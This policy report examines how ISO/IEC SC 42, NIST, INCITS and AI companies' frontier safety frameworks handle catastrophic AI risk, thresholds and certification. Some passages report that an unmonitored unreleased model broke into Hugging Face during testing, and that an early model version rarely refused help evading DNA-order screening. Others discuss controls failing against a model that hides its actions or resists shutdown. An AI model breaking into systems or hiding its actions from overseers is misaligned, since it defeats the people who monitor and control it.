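The Frontier Model Forum commented on NIST's testing outline in September 2025, nine months before ANSI announced the frontier project. Its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) compares frontier models with a system that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. That system takes one kind of input and gives a narrow range of answers, so its testers know roughly what could go wrong. A general-purpose model can do so much that testers can't list all its abilities and risks in advance.

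The Forum therefore asked NIST to add an appendix on advanced general-purpose AI, drawing on the Forum's own technical reports and similar practices, and to pass the draft to SC 42. If NIST agreed to both requests, testing methods that the Forum's members had worked out among themselves could reach an international committee in a US government draft. Other people could object, and some of the methods may well be the best available. But it is harder to remove a sentence from a later draft than to add it to the first, especially for a critic who joins after the companies and NIST have already agreed on it.

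The Forum also wants the standard to say more about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do with other tools. This comparison makes sense when a model only repeats what is in a library book, but less sense when it includes other companies' models. If five companies release equally dangerous models one after another, each of the last four can report that its model added almost nothing. How much risk a company finds depends heavily on which tools the standard lets it count as already available, and the Forum's comment refers only to "other available applications and resources".

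NIST may not adopt the appendix. It plans a general framework for testing that does not focus on specific methods, while the Forum's reports describe such methods in some detail. The INCITS project would suit that material better, though neither NIST nor INCITS has announced a link between that project and the zero draft.

### More rights, less speed

The formal procedure, unlike the Forum, lets outsiders take a seat on the committee and vote, require it to answer their objections, and appeal. If the committee can't resolve an objection, the voting members have to see it. None of this guarantees a safer threshold, because a committee can answer every objection and still keep its text. But the procedure leaves a record of who objected and why, which a regulator could later use to judge how much weight the standard deserves.

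Exercising these rights takes time. Under ANSI's rules, the comment period on the project notice lasts 30 days. An interested party in another World Trade Organization member country can then ask for at least 60 days to comment on the draft, with exceptions for matters such as safety. Together, these periods take at least 90 days, or almost 13 weeks. If someone alleges a conflict with another standard, discussing and reporting on it can take up to 120 more days. The committee also needs time to write the text, answer objections, hold a ballot and hear appeals, although it can do some of this during the comment periods. By comparison, the Forum published its first four technical reports on frontier frameworks over 15 weeks, between 22 April and 4 August 2025.

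NIST's pilot has not been quick either. NIST launched it in March 2025 and published the first full draft 16 months later, and the formal process is still to come. The pilot may save time at the committee stage, but nobody can tell how much until a committee finishes a standard that began as a zero draft.

ANSI allows faster revision once a standard is published. A standards developer can put the standard under continuous maintenance, so that people can propose changes at any time and the committee can revise it without a new project notice. Changes still have to go through public comment and a vote. A company can change its own framework much faster, either because it has found a new danger or because its next model would fail the current version.

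## How ISO and IEC write AI standards, and what ISO/IEC 42001 requires

If INCITS finishes its framework, the result will be an American standard. To get the same text accepted abroad, its supporters would have to take it to SC 42, where the United States has one vote. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the subcommittee has 49 participating members (P-members), which must vote on its proposals and drafts. Another 26 countries are observers (O-members), which can comment and attend meetings.

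### How an engineer comes to speak for a country

ISO's members are national standards bodies, and IEC's are national committees. Some countries have a different organisation for each, but in a joint committee such as SC 42 they must send one delegation and cast one vote. ANSI is the American member of ISO and belongs to IEC through the US National Committee, as it explained in *National experts sought for new standards committee on artificial intelligence* (2018).

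Suppose a Microsoft engineer wants to change an SC 42 draft on testing AI systems. She can't represent Microsoft on SC 42, because companies aren't members, but she can join the INCITS committee on AI and persuade it to make her change part of the American position. The American side can also appoint her to the SC 42 working group that is writing the draft.

Her role depends on which meeting she is in. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, which govern all ISO and IEC committees (ISO/IEC, 2026), experts in a working group act in a personal capacity, so she could argue against the American position. If she joined the American delegation to a plenary meeting, she would have to present the position her country had agreed. Microsoft could pay for her time in both cases. A company with offices in several countries can also put staff on several national committees, which gives it more than one way to take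 part in SC 42.

As SC 42's secretariat, ANSI circulates drafts, compiles comments and organises meetings. The Directives require it to set aside any national position in that role. ANSI also nominates the chair, whom the parent committee must approve by a two-thirds vote. Wael William Diab, an American, has chaired SC 42 since its founding, and ISO lists his term as ending in 2027. The Directives limit a chair to nine years in total, so SC 42 will probably have a new chair in 2028.

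The chair has no vote but decides, with the secretariat's advice, whether the members have reached consensus on a draft. That includes deciding whether an objection is sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. Even if it is, the chair only has to try to resolve it in good faith, and the objectors can appeal.

### From proposal to publication

ISO (2026) told its members in May that a new edition of the Directives would apply from 5 October 2026. The table gives its rules for an international standard in a committee of SC 42's size.

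| Stage | What happens | What the draft needs to go forward | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Members explore an idea that isn't ready for a proposal | A formal proposal | Up to 24 months |
| Proposal | P-members vote on whether to start the project | Two-thirds of the P-members voting, at least five of which must also name experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | Consensus in the group | No fixed period |
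| Committee (the chair can omit it) | P-members and O-members comment | Consensus among P-members, as the chair judges it | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies can vote | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Approval (only if the enquiry draft needs technical changes) | All national bodies can vote on the final text | The same as at the enquiry stage | 6 weeks |
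| Publication | ISO and IEC correct errors and publish | Nothing further | Up to 6 weeks |

At their default lengths, the three votes and one round of comments take 38 weeks. Writing the draft and answering the comments usually take much longer. A project has 36 months to reach the approval stage, and an international standard can get one extension of up to a year. After that, ISO and IEC automatically cancel the project. A project that started when Anthropic published its first frontier safety framework, in late 2023, could have reached its final vote on time in late 2026.

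ISO and IEC also have quicker routes to publication. A technical specification, which suits a subject that is still developing, can skip the enquiry stage and needs only an eight-week ballot with two-thirds of P-members in favour. A committee that sees an urgent market need can also adopt an outside organisation's published document as a Publicly Available Specification. A Frontier Model Forum report could in principle enter the international system this way, without a working group first writing its own text.

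Published standards can also stay the same for a long time. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that committees typically revise them every five years, although they can start sooner. From May 2027, each document will instead have a "stability date" by which its committee must decide whether to keep, change or withdraw it.

### A ballot with numbers

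Suppose 40 of SC 42's 49 P-members vote yes or no on an enquiry draft, and the other nine abstain. If 28 vote yes and 12 vote no, the draft has 70% support, which is more than two-thirds. It still fails, because the 12 no votes are 30% of the total and the limit is 25%.

If eight countries that aren't P-members also vote yes, the no votes are 12 out of 48, exactly a quarter, and the draft passes. Countries that have never sent an expert to SC 42 can therefore decide the result.

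A no vote counts only if the country gives technical reasons for it. If three of the 12 objectors gave none, the draft would pass even without the eight extra votes, because only nine of the remaining 37 votes would be against it.

If 40 P-members vote and nobody else does, it takes 11 no votes to block a draft. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, have one vote each, so their companies can't stop a draft through their own national bodies alone. But a strict standard for frontier models would also need votes from many countries that have no frontier developer and may have few people who can judge its technical content.

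### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, their management system standard for AI, in December 2023. Both a hospital that buys an AI diagnostic tool and a company that trains frontier models can use the standard.

The first three clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 cover scope, references and definitions. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same structure as ISO's other management system standards. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, can therefore reuse much of its existing system.

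| Clause | What the organisation must do | What it largely decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out whose needs matter and define what the management system covers | Which products, teams and sites to include |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Most of the policy's content |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and impacts, choose controls and set objectives | How much risk is acceptable and which controls are necessary |
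| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and records | How much to spend and what skills the work needs |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments | How often to repeat them, apart from after significant changes |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor the system, audit it internally and have top management review it | What to measure and how |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and keep improving the system | Which corrections are enough |

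Clause 6 has the most bearing on safety. It requires two assessments, one of risks and one of how the AI system could affect individuals, groups and societies. The impact assessment matters because a company's interests don't always match the public's. If a model helped someone cause an epidemic, its developer might face a lawsuit while other people died. The organisation must consider the results of the impact assessment when it assesses risk, but the standard sets no level of harm at which the organisation must stop.

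#### The annex of controls

Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures for dealing with risks. They come under nine headings: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI system's life cycle, data, information for users and others, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. One control is a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role in an AI system. Others cover records of where data came from, logs of what a system does, and plans for telling users about incidents. Annex B gives guidance on putting each control into practice.

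The controls in Annex A are general. The one on testing, for example, requires the organisation to define how it will verify and validate an AI system and to set criteria for using those measures. Annex A doesn't name a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, or set a score that should prevent the model's release.

An organisation doesn't have to use all 38 controls. After assessing its risks, it works out which controls it needs and compares them with Annex A to check for gaps. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and explains why it included or left out each control. A company that only uses AI it buys might leave out the controls on preparing training data. Organisations can also add their own controls, and a frontier developer could add one for testing biological capabilities.

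A developer can leave out controls in Annex A, but not requirements in clauses 4 to 10. If it omitted the control on societal impacts, it would still have to assess those impacts, because clause 6 requires it. But the developer would decide which impacts were serious and what to do about them. Its management would then have to approve the plan for dealing with the risks and accept whatever risk remained.

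#### How a company could conform and still release a dangerous model

Suppose a developer trains a model that can guide people through making a dangerous virus. The developer records the danger in its risk assessment and adds a filter to block harmful requests. Its criteria allow release if the filter blocks at least 95% of these requests in testing. The filter blocks 97%, management accepts the remaining risk in writing, and the developer releases the model.

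If the screen works as well in use as in testing, someone who sends 100 dangerous requests will get about three answers. Those may be enough to get past the hardest step. Yet the company has assessed the risk, chosen a control, tested it against its own criteria and kept the records. If the rest of its management system is in order, it could conform to ISO/IEC 42001 and receive a certificate from an outside auditor.

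The company could also have defined its management system to cover only the AI service it sells to businesses. Its research models might then fall outside the system, even if they were more capable and staff throughout the company used them.

ISO/IEC 42001 can still prevent some accidents. A company would have trouble conforming if it had never considered the virus risk, had no one responsible for it, or never checked whether its screen worked. Companies do make such mistakes, and an internal audit may find them. The standard is much less useful against a company that understands the danger and decides to accept it.

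### The companion standards

Several other SC 42 documents support ISO/IEC 42001:

- ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI terms, and DIN's *ISO/IEC 22989 AMD 2* records that work on a second amendment began in October 2025.
- ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks and builds on ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management.
- ISO/IEC 42005, from May 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect people and society.
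- ISO/IEC 42006, from July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001.
- ISO/IEC 38507 advises boards of directors on governing the use of AI.

Most of these documents cost money. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for its specification on controllability, for example. That is a small amount for a company, but buying several standards to check what they require may be a noticeable expense for a small charity.

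### Work on newer models

SC 42 had 61 active projects in September 2025, and a few concern the kinds of models that frontier developers build. ISO/IEC 42119-8 comes closest to frontier safety testing. It is a technical specification for assessing AI systems that take in text and produce text, and it covers red teaming, in which testers try to make a system behave badly. Singapore proposed it, and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind for generative AI.

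The ballot on that proposal closed on 10 June 2025, according to ISO/IEC. SC 42 discussed the project at its April 2026 plenary in Singapore, and ISO/IEC list it as an approved work item for which a working group has prepared a draft. Under the 36-month rule, the project would have until about mid-2028 to reach the approval stage. It treats safety as part of quality, so the specification may cover ordinary errors, such as wrong train times, as well as accurate but dangerous answers about viruses.

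The editor of 42119-8 is James Gealy of SaferAI, a French non-profit that models AI risks. According to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), he also leads a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. That project could come closer to covering the risks in frontier safety frameworks, but it is at the earliest stage and will lapse if it doesn't become a formal proposal within 24 months. His two roles show that someone from outside the AI companies can take a central role in the work. But an editor has to follow the working group's instructions, so he can't settle a disputed threshold himself.

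Other projects are at early stages. P-members had until 9 December 2025 to vote on ISO/IEC's *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models*, and until 21 April 2026 to vote on its *Requirements and Guidance for the organizational implementation of human-machine teaming*. Another project, which ISO/IEC list as newly registered, would specify what an AI incident report should contain. If companies reported incidents in the same form, a regulator could compare them and see whether the same failure was happening in several models.

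SC 42 has already published one document related to loss of control, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200. ISO/IEC (2024) describe it as a basic framework for controllability. It covers how to observe an automated system's state and transfer control of it. This suits a self-driving vehicle that hands over to a person when it meets something it can't deal with. It would help less with a model that hid what it was doing, because operators can't take over in time if they don't know anything is wrong.

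SC 42's 2025 plans include work within 12 months on data management for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Within 36 months, they include possible projects on how agents work with people. One working group lists a "potential AGI related topic" for five or more years ahead, referring to artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Some AI developers expect to build AGI sooner than that, and if they do, any standard would come after the technology.

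### Why an ISO standard matters to governments

A government may have to take account of an ISO standard even if it voted against the standard or took no part in writing it. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade aims to stop countries from using technical rules to keep out foreign products. It requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly finished, unless those standards would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective, such as protecting health or national security.

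A regulation that matches the international standard and pursues one of the objectives named in the agreement is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another country can try to show otherwise.

A dispute over sardines shows how the rule works. The European Union let sellers label preserved fish "sardines" only if it came from one species, found mainly in European waters. Peru sold a different species and pointed to an international food standard that let sellers call it sardines if they added a description such as the country of origin. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru because the EU had not used the standard as a basis for its regulation and Peru had shown that the standard would protect consumers well enough.

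A similar case about frontier AI would be harder to win. The agreement's rules on technical regulations concern products, and a company that sells access to a model over the internet may be supplying a service. A government that wanted to require tests for biological capabilities could also argue that a management system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 is an ineffective way to prevent a pandemic. That argument might be harder to make if SC 42 published a weak standard on those tests.

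The WTO also looks at how a body writes its standards. ISO/IEC list six principles a WTO committee set for international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries. A document that six AI companies agreed on among themselves would be unlikely to meet them, so the companies have a reason to take their practices to SC 42.

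### China's part in SC 42

China has taken part in SC 42 from the beginning and hosted its first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018. It has one vote, like the United States, but holds fewer of the leading positions. In September 2025 Ning Sun of China led the working group on computational approaches, which covers topics such as how to measure an AI system's performance. Of the other four working groups, Ireland led two, and the United States and Japan led one each.

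China is also writing many AI standards at home. SESEC (2026), a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, reports that Chinese committees had identified 280 standards for their national AI framework by July 2025, including 83 national standards and 197 for particular sectors. They cover subjects including AI agents, robots, and safety and governance. China can propose any of this work to SC 42, where the proposal would need the same two-thirds vote as one from Singapore.

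SC 42 matters for frontier safety partly because few other bodies bring China and the United States together. No Chinese company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and the INCITS project is American. Chinese and American engineers in SC 42 can at least agree on what a term means or how to run a test, though neither government has to make its developers use the resulting standards.

### Proposals to involve AI safety institutes

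AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain and the United States set up the first in 2023, and several other countries followed. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argues that they could bring SC 42 technical knowledge without a company's commercial interests. It compares three ways for them to work on standards:

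| Who would take part | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries and the EU that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All the countries in SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting what happens inside a model |

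The ratings suggest that the most urgent standard, on thresholds, should come from the smallest group. That would probably be faster, because the Seoul signatories have most of the institutes and broadly similar interests. But China didn't sign, so Chinese developers would have little reason to follow the thresholds. A closed group of governments might also fail the WTO's test of openness, in which case other countries would have no duty to base their regulations on its standard. The signatories could avoid this by agreeing on a draft among themselves and then proposing it to SC 42, much as NIST plans to submit its zero drafts to standards developers.

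AI safety institutes can already take part in SC 42's work in two ways. One is through a formal liaison, which lets an outside organisation follow the work and send people to working groups but not vote. ISO's list of liaisons includes Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. It doesn't include any AI safety institute or the Frontier Model Forum. An institute can also join through its own country's standards body. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could do so through NIST's place on the INCITS committee.

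## What the general AI standards leave out about catastrophic risk

SC 42 wrote its main standards on AI risk with narrow systems in mind, such as a program that sorts job applications. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that most of this work predates frontier AI. The frontier developers wrote their safety frameworks separately, with their own terms and methods. In October 2025, researchers led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a comparison of the standards and the frameworks.

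### The Oxford comparison

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with four ISO and IEC documents. The four are ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management; ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI; ISO/IEC Guide 51, on safety in standards; and ISO 14971, on medical devices. The paper follows the stages of risk management in order, from assigning responsibility to choosing safeguards. It mostly leaves aside ISO/IEC 42001 because that standard covers a whole management system, of which risk is only one part.

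The researchers compared documents, so they may have missed steps that a company takes in private but leaves out of its framework. Several of the 23 authors, including James Gealy, who edits SC 42's testing specification, also work on standards and may value them more than an AI company would.

The frameworks and the standards have the same broad outline. Both make senior people responsible for risk, call for outside advice and regular updates, and have the developer compare its findings with criteria it set in advance.

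The frameworks are more concrete. Microsoft looks for early signs of a dangerous capability and runs a deeper test only if it finds them. Google tests its models with added tools, because people who build on them will add tools too. Some frameworks also provide for outside testing or reporting serious incidents, which general risk standards rarely cover.

The standards deal more thoroughly with the reasoning behind risk criteria than the frameworks do. Under ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation setting its criteria should consider how it will measure likelihood and consequences, and how it will treat several risks that occur together. The frameworks seldom explain why a threshold is where it is. Anthropic was among the most explicit, because it modelled its safety levels loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials.

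The standards also require an organisation to search for risks, while the frameworks mostly start from a list. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a danger goes on the main list only if it is plausible, severe, new, measurable, and either immediate or irreversible. The requirement that it be measurable is awkward, because a danger can be large even if nobody knows how to measure it. OpenAI put a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown in a separate category for further research.

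Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards for frontier AI keep the frameworks' tests and triggers but require developers to justify each threshold, connect it to likelihood and severity, and record how they reached their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by outside experts, similarly found that frameworks do not fully align with international risk management standards and typically have no explicit numerical limits on risk.

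### Two ways to reason about risk

Guide 51 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. ISO 31000 defines it more widely, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the objectives are the organisation's own. Under that definition, a developer that wants to beat its competitors could list a month's delay as a risk alongside an epidemic. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives Guide 51 priority because Guide 51 concentrates on harm to people.

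Suppose a developer estimates that releasing its model would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people by 1 in 10,000. On average, the release would cause 100 deaths a year. The developer can compare that number with deaths from other dangers, and with the lives the model might save through medical research. But if another expert thinks the chance would rise by 1 in 100, the estimate becomes 10,000 deaths a year, and records of past attacks can't show which estimate is right.

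Frontier frameworks mostly don't require agreement on the probability of an attack, because a capability threshold applies whenever a model has the dangerous ability. But nobody knows how much risk a threshold represents, or whether a company's thresholds for biology and for automated AI research represent the same amount.

The aircraft industry sets a numerical limit on failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely, which Ziosi and colleagues cite as less than one per billion flight hours. That is about one failure in 114,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers can divide this allowance among the plane's systems and check each one.

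A capability threshold also does not depend on how many people will use a model. A model just below the threshold with a billion users could be more dangerous than one just above it that only 50 vetted laboratories can use. An estimate of likelihood would take this into account.

### A model that helps novices make a weapon

Suppose a new model substantially helps people with basic training in biology towards making a known biological weapon. This is close to a real case. OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a High rating means a model can give novices "meaningful" help of this kind, though the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

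| Step | ISO-style risk process | Threshold-based framework |
|---|---|---|
| Find the danger | Search for foreseeable harms, including this one | Start from a list that already includes biological weapons |
| Measure it | Estimate how likely an attack is and how many people it would hurt | Test whether the model gives novices the help the threshold describes |
| Judge it | Compare the estimate with the firm's own risk criteria | Decide whether the model has reached the threshold |
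| Respond | Choose and justify safeguards, then assess the remaining risk | Put the safeguards for that threshold in place before release |
| What the firm decides | The criteria, the estimates and how much remaining risk to accept | The threshold, which tests count and whether the safeguards are good enough |

ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 give guidance, so by themselves they don't oblige a developer to do anything. A developer has to assess and treat risks if it claims to conform to ISO/IEC 42001, or if a law or contract requires it.

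Guide 51 ranks safeguards, with safe design first, protective devices second and information for users last. Following that order, the developer would consider keeping hazardous biology out of the training data before relying on a filter. Warnings to users would help little, because the attacker is a user. But if the developer judged an attack unlikely enough, it could accept the risk and release the model with its ordinary safeguards.

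OpenAI's 2025 framework gives the company less discretion at that point. Once OpenAI decides that a model has reached the High capability level in biology, the company must strengthen its security and must have safeguards against misuse in place before release. It considers the likelihood of harm later, when it judges whether those safeguards reduce the risk enough. A group of senior staff makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the decision.

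*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the site AI Lab Watch, points out that OpenAI could interpret its High threshold for biology as helping 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among 10,000 would-be attackers, one would succeed under the first reading and all 10,000 under the second. According to the critique, it is also unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse have to provide.

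Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, which include filters, access controls and security measures. It also recommends that any developer whose models reach the threshold make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee that it will.

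Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic argued that a developer that stopped alone would fall behind less careful ones. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but came to think it was better to be honest about the limits than to make a promise the company would not keep. A shared standard could reduce the disadvantage of stopping, but only if the other developers followed it.

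OpenAI has started to combine the two approaches. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, uses the same threshold for novices but adds estimates of probability and severity. The company also applies safety margins, and records why it accepts the remaining risk and what could make that judgement wrong. This framework covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people, whereas "severe harm" in the 2025 framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

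#### What happened when OpenAI reached a threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply Critical, its highest threshold for cyberattacks. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. After more tests, it confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI acted on incomplete evidence and did not first have to estimate how many attacks Astra might cause.

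Between those two announcements, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The 2025 version called for OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards. Most of the framework dates from 2023, so a revision may have been due, but it came just as the rule on halting development was likely to apply.

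### Why a pass mark is hard to set

A performance standard for biological risk would need a threshold, such as a test score above which a developer must add safeguards. Such scores are becoming less useful as AI models improve. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model far exceeded the median expert on every knowledge test it was given, including the virology test that the AI Safety Fund helped pay for. If every new model beats the experts, a threshold at expert level can't distinguish the more dangerous models. A high score also doesn't show that a novice could do the laboratory work with the model's help.

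GPT-6.2 Astra did better than its predecessor on some of these tests and worse on others, so a standard would also need a rule for combining the results. The tests keep changing, too. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several that were new to him, including one that checks whether a model can predict the results of unpublished experiments. A committee that had fixed its list of tests a year earlier could easily have missed them.

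Small trials add statistical uncertainty. In the earlier example, 10 of 100 novices succeed without a model and 25 of another 100 succeed with one. The best estimate is 15 extra successes per 100 people, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 25. With only 20 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from below zero to almost 40. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies rarely explain how uncertainty affects their thresholds.

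A larger trial would not show whether the testers had drawn out the model's full capabilities. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. In October 2024, Anthropic recorded in its public log of policy changes that some of its tests had left out basic prompting techniques, though it thought the effect was probably small (Anthropic, 2026). It also could not confidently predict the safety buffer its policy mentioned. By February 2026, Anthropic found it harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and its assessments were more subjective than it wanted.

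In a threshold-based framework, safeguards depend on the developer's estimate of a model's abilities, so a low estimate can leave a dangerous model without them. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

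Models also change after testing. When SecureBio turned off the outer filters on an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, the model rarely refused to help evade companies' checks on DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. SecureBio received the early version on 26 October and the update on 6 November, so some of its results were out of date within two weeks. Versions with all their filters on refused throughout. This update made the model safer, but a later one could make it less safe.

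Accident records can't replace the tests. Suppose frontier models have been in use for three years without causing an epidemic. If the yearly chance of one were 63%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in three years, so the record rules out only yearly chances above 63% with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the yearly chance is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without an epidemic. Almost everyone would estimate a chance far below 63%, but the reasons for that estimate have to come from understanding how attacks work.

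Nuclear engineers also have few disasters to learn from, but they understand how a reactor works. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a paper from MIRI, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that running a nuclear plant legally requires deep understanding and several layers of protection. As a result, operators can often recover even from multiple unprecedented failures. MIRI thinks that in several places, frontier AI safety frameworks fall short of even the basic standards of a mature industry.

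### What a standard could require now

A committee can start work before a pass mark is settled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* separates questions on which scientists disagree from cases where companies don't apply methods that experts already accept. A standard could deal with many of those cases now.

For example, a standard could require each developer to document its threat model, including what evidence would show that the threshold was set at the wrong level. Companies rarely publish their threat models, and some details could help attackers, but an auditor could read them in confidence.

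A standard could also require a stated margin, such as having the whole confidence interval fall below the developer's threshold. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 20 extra successes per 100 novices. In the trial with 100 people in each group, the best estimate was 15, but the interval reached 25, so the developer would have to treat the model as dangerous. To bring the top of the interval down to 20 at the same success rates, it would need about 430 people in each group. The rule gives the developer a reason to run a better trial or add safeguards, and it works even though nobody knows the true probability of an attack.

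Margins that allow for poor prompting or future tools would be much rougher. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes numerical metrics and clearly defined thresholds, alongside risk modelling and open-ended attempts to make a model misbehave. Together, these would at least make a developer's assumptions easier to see and dispute.

Some safety rules don't require probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. For a model that could help with a weapon, this could mean that if one safeguard fails, another must still stop the user from getting the crucial help. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have failed such a rule on the DNA task, even though its outer filters worked, because the model itself rarely refused. The safeguards would also have to fail independently,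 but a clever jailbreak might defeat several at once.

Repeat tests would help with models that change. METR lists testing during training and before and after release among the common elements of company frameworks, so many developers already accept the idea. A standard could also require a new test whenever the developer changes a model's safeguards, and tests at fixed intervals because attackers' tools improve even when the model stays the same.

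Outsiders can already check work of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management, and gives the reasoning for each of its 780 judgements. SecureBio checks its own reports against AEF-1, a published set of rules for transparent independent assessments.

Anthropic prefers to let developers choose their methods because it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It accepts that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and suggests that standards bodies or auditors could review developers' arguments. Reviewers would need to watch for a conflict of interest. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic itself argued that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because that would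 trigger costly safeguards or even a pause.

A developer could meet all these requirements and still accept a risk that most people would reject. The INCITS project or SC 42 could try to set a common risk limit, as aviation has done. But a limit on deaths from AI also depends on how much risk the public will accept in return for the benefits, and a technical committee has no special authority to decide that.

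## How conformity is checked, and who checks the checkers

A developer can say that it follows ISO/IEC 42001 without letting anyone check. Customers who want more than its word can ask the developer for a certificate from a certification body, an outside company that audits organisations against a standard. The developer chooses the certification body and pays its fees.

### From scope to certificate

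Certification bodies also have standards to follow. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of every kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for those that audit AI management systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from an Indian accreditation body, sets out the requirements of both standards clause by clause. According to ISO (2025), SC 42 prepared ISO/IEC 42006. The same subcommittee wrote the standard for developers.

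The developer first defines which products, teams and sites it wants the certificate to cover, known as the scope. The certifier must make sure the scope includes all the significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. If the developer runs its models in another company's data centre, its risk assessment must cover that connection too.

The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the developer's documents, such as its AI policy, risk assessment and statement of applicability, and decide whether the developer is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff, watch them work and read records to find out whether the developer follows its own procedures.

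Suppose those procedures require a biology test before every release, and the developer released ten models last year. An auditor might pick three and ask for their test reports. If one is missing, she records a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement. Before the certifier grants a certificate, the developer must correct any major nonconformity and the certifier must verify the correction. For a minor one, the developer only needs an acceptable plan to correct it. But if the developer skipped the test for only one of the ten releases, a random sample of three would miss that release seven times out of ten. Every audit report must include a warning that the auditors worked from a sample.

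Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with surveillance audits every year, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains. These audits don't have to cover the whole system. The certifier may also visit at short notice, or unannounced, to investigate a complaint, and it must suspend the certificate if the developer seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements.

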